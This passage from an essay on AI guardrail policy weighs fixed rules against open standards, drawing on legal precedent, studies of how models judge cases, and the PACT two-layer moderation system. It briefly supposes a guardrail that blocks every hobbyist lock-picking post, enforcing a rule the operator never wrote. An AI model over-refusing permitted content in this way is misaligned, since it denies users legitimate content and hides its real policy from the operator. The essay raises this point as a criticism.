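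The rule may have constrained the judges more than the standard did, though even under the rule their decisions were less predictable than the researchers expected. Neither group favoured the more sympathetic party, but both were somewhat biased towards plaintiffs. Judges who were supposed to apply the standard tended to decide as the old rule required. They seem to have read the familiar rule into the vague standard, much as a guardrail keeps giving its usual verdict when the policy in its prompt changes.

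Language models seem to follow precedent more closely than human judges do. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a task from an earlier experiment on 31 federal judges. The model decided an appeal in an imaginary war crimes case. Different versions of the case varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy didn't. The defendant's personal qualities had influenced the human judges, at least slightly.

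This is encouraging for anyone who wants a guardrail to apply rules as written. It is weaker evidence about standards, because sympathy was legally irrelevant in the war crimes case, so ignoring it was correct. Under a standard like due care, a decision-maker has to notice unusual circumstances, such as Pokora's boxcars, and decide how much they matter. A model that ignores irrelevant details could still miss relevant ones. GPT-4o is also an old model now.

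In an April 2026 lecture, Eric Posner described another experiment, which posed a complicated question about which jurisdiction's law applies. Human judges were inconsistent and sometimes made mistakes about the facts or the law. The AI models were completely consistent and made no mistakes. Posner suggested that this apparent strength may also be a weakness, because law students also apply the law rigidly and few people would want them as judges.

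Suppose a guardrail model is given the standard about locks and blocks every hobbyist who picks a padlock at a bench. This consistency means the model is, in effect, applying a rule that hobbies don't count as education. The operator didn't write that rule, can't read it anywhere, and can discover it only by collecting many verdicts and looking for a pattern, since, as Posner points out, the reasons a model writes may not be what produced its decision.

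Another model might have decided the same question the other way. In *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, Rizner discusses how language models differ on an old dispute among lawyers. Some lawyers regard a contract as a promise that it is wrong to break, while others regard it as an option that lets each side either perform or pay damages. Drawing on a 2025 study he wrote with Matthew Krzus, Rizner concludes that choosing a language model is now "an exercise of legal judgment".

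Moderation policies differ from contracts, but the same thing could easily happen with "legitimate". If one model treats hobbies as education and another doesn't, an operator that upgrades from the first to the second changes its policy without editing the text. Under a rule about licensed accounts, the upgrade could still introduce errors, but the operator could identify them by checking the register of licenses. Under the standard, it couldn't tell from the written policy which model was wrong. An operator that uses standards should therefore treat the model version as part of the policy and test any new model on a set of past decisions before switching.

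### What an operator can swap

Whether a change of policy affects detection depends on what changes. For the site with videos about locks, the possibilities look like this.

| Change | What happens to detection |
|---|---|
| Send posts to a moderator instead of blocking them | Nothing |
| Remove the exception for locksmiths | Nothing |
| Add an exception for antique locks | The detector needs a new question |
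| Narrow the meaning of "legitimate" when the detector reports legitimacy | The detector needs a new definition and probably new labels |
| Narrow the meaning of "legitimate" when a model reads the policy | There is no separate detection, so any verdict could change |

The exception for antique locks is a rule, but the existing findings can't express it, so not every rule is easy to swap. The advantage of a rule is that the operator can tell in advance what is missing and fix it by adding one question.

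An operator can also begin with a standard and write rules as it learns. It could have people or a model apply "legitimate educational purpose" to the first few thousand posts, record the decisions, and turn the ones that recur into rules. Cardozo's opinion is a warning against writing rules too early. Holmes had generalised from one accident to every driver, and Cardozo thought that courts should be especially careful about laying down rules of conduct when there is "no background of experience" behind them.

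A builder may want to let operators change some limits but not others. *Beyond Static Alignment* (Si, Sun et al., 2026) describes PACT, a chatbot that combines fixed and adjustable policies. PACT classifies each request before answering it, so it does a guardrail's job itself. Its global policy covers 18 critical risks, including child sexual exploitation, biological weapons and money laundering. The model learns this policy in training, and operators can't override it. Operators add their own categories in the prompt, such as gambling or political satire, and choose whether the chatbot should comply, refuse or "guide", which means declining the risky part and offering something constructive.

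The model checks the global policy first. If a request matches one of the critical risks, the model applies the fixed response without checking the operator's policy. Otherwise, it classifies the request under the operator's categories and looks up the response. If no category fits, it uses the global policy.

Si and colleagues tested this on 5,361 requests in five categories that the model hadn't seen in training. For each request, they randomly chose whether the operator's policy was to comply or to guide. The score is the average helpfulness of the answers, each rated from 0 to 1 and counted as negative if the answer is unacceptable. PACT's advantage came entirely from requests where the operator allowed the content, on which it scored 0.885, compared with 0.541 for the next best model. Where the operator wanted the chatbot to guide, PACT scored 0.228, slightly below all the others.

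The full system averaged 0.557 on this test, while a version that answered without first choosing a category and looking up the response averaged 0.234. This supports part of the case for separation, since an operator gets much more control when the model has to choose a category before it acts. But the prompt also contains the operator's chosen response for each category, so the model has this information when it classifies a request. PACT's classifications are invariant only if they stay the same when an operator changes "comply" to "refuse".

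The global policy is less like a rule than it looks. Child sexual exploitation is a good subject for a fixed limit, because hardly any operator wants an exception and most cases are clear. The category for "illicit" surveillance suits a fixed limit less well, because it includes bypassing encryption, which read literally covers a lesson on recovering files from one's own locked laptop. PACT's builder has already decided what is illicit, though a company that teaches computer security would want to decide that for itself.

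PACT also largely determines what "educational purpose" can mean. To produce the training labels, Si and colleagues told a model to consider only what information a request would obtain, and to ignore any framing as research, fiction or news and any claim that its purpose was safety, defence or education. This is sensible, because anyone can type "for education only" above instructions for stealing a bike. But the instructions applied to the operators' categories as well as the global ones. If an operator adds "unless there is a legitimate educational purpose" to its own policy, the model applying it was trained on labels made by disregarding such purposes. In a chat, the user's own account is often the only evidence of purpose, so the exception might have very little effect.

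About 7% of the requests in the tests of operators' policies triggered the global policy, and Si and colleagues left them out of the scores for control. They list these requests among those that the operators' policies allowed, so the percentage gives a rough idea of how often the two layers conflict. Si and colleagues acknowledge that there are "ambiguous gray zones" between the layers and that finding the right balance needs more work. An operator can fix a mistake in the adjustable layer with a few minutes of editing, but a mistake in the global policy affects every operator until the model is retrained. This is a good reason to put only fairly clear rules in the global policy and leave words like "illicit" to the operators.
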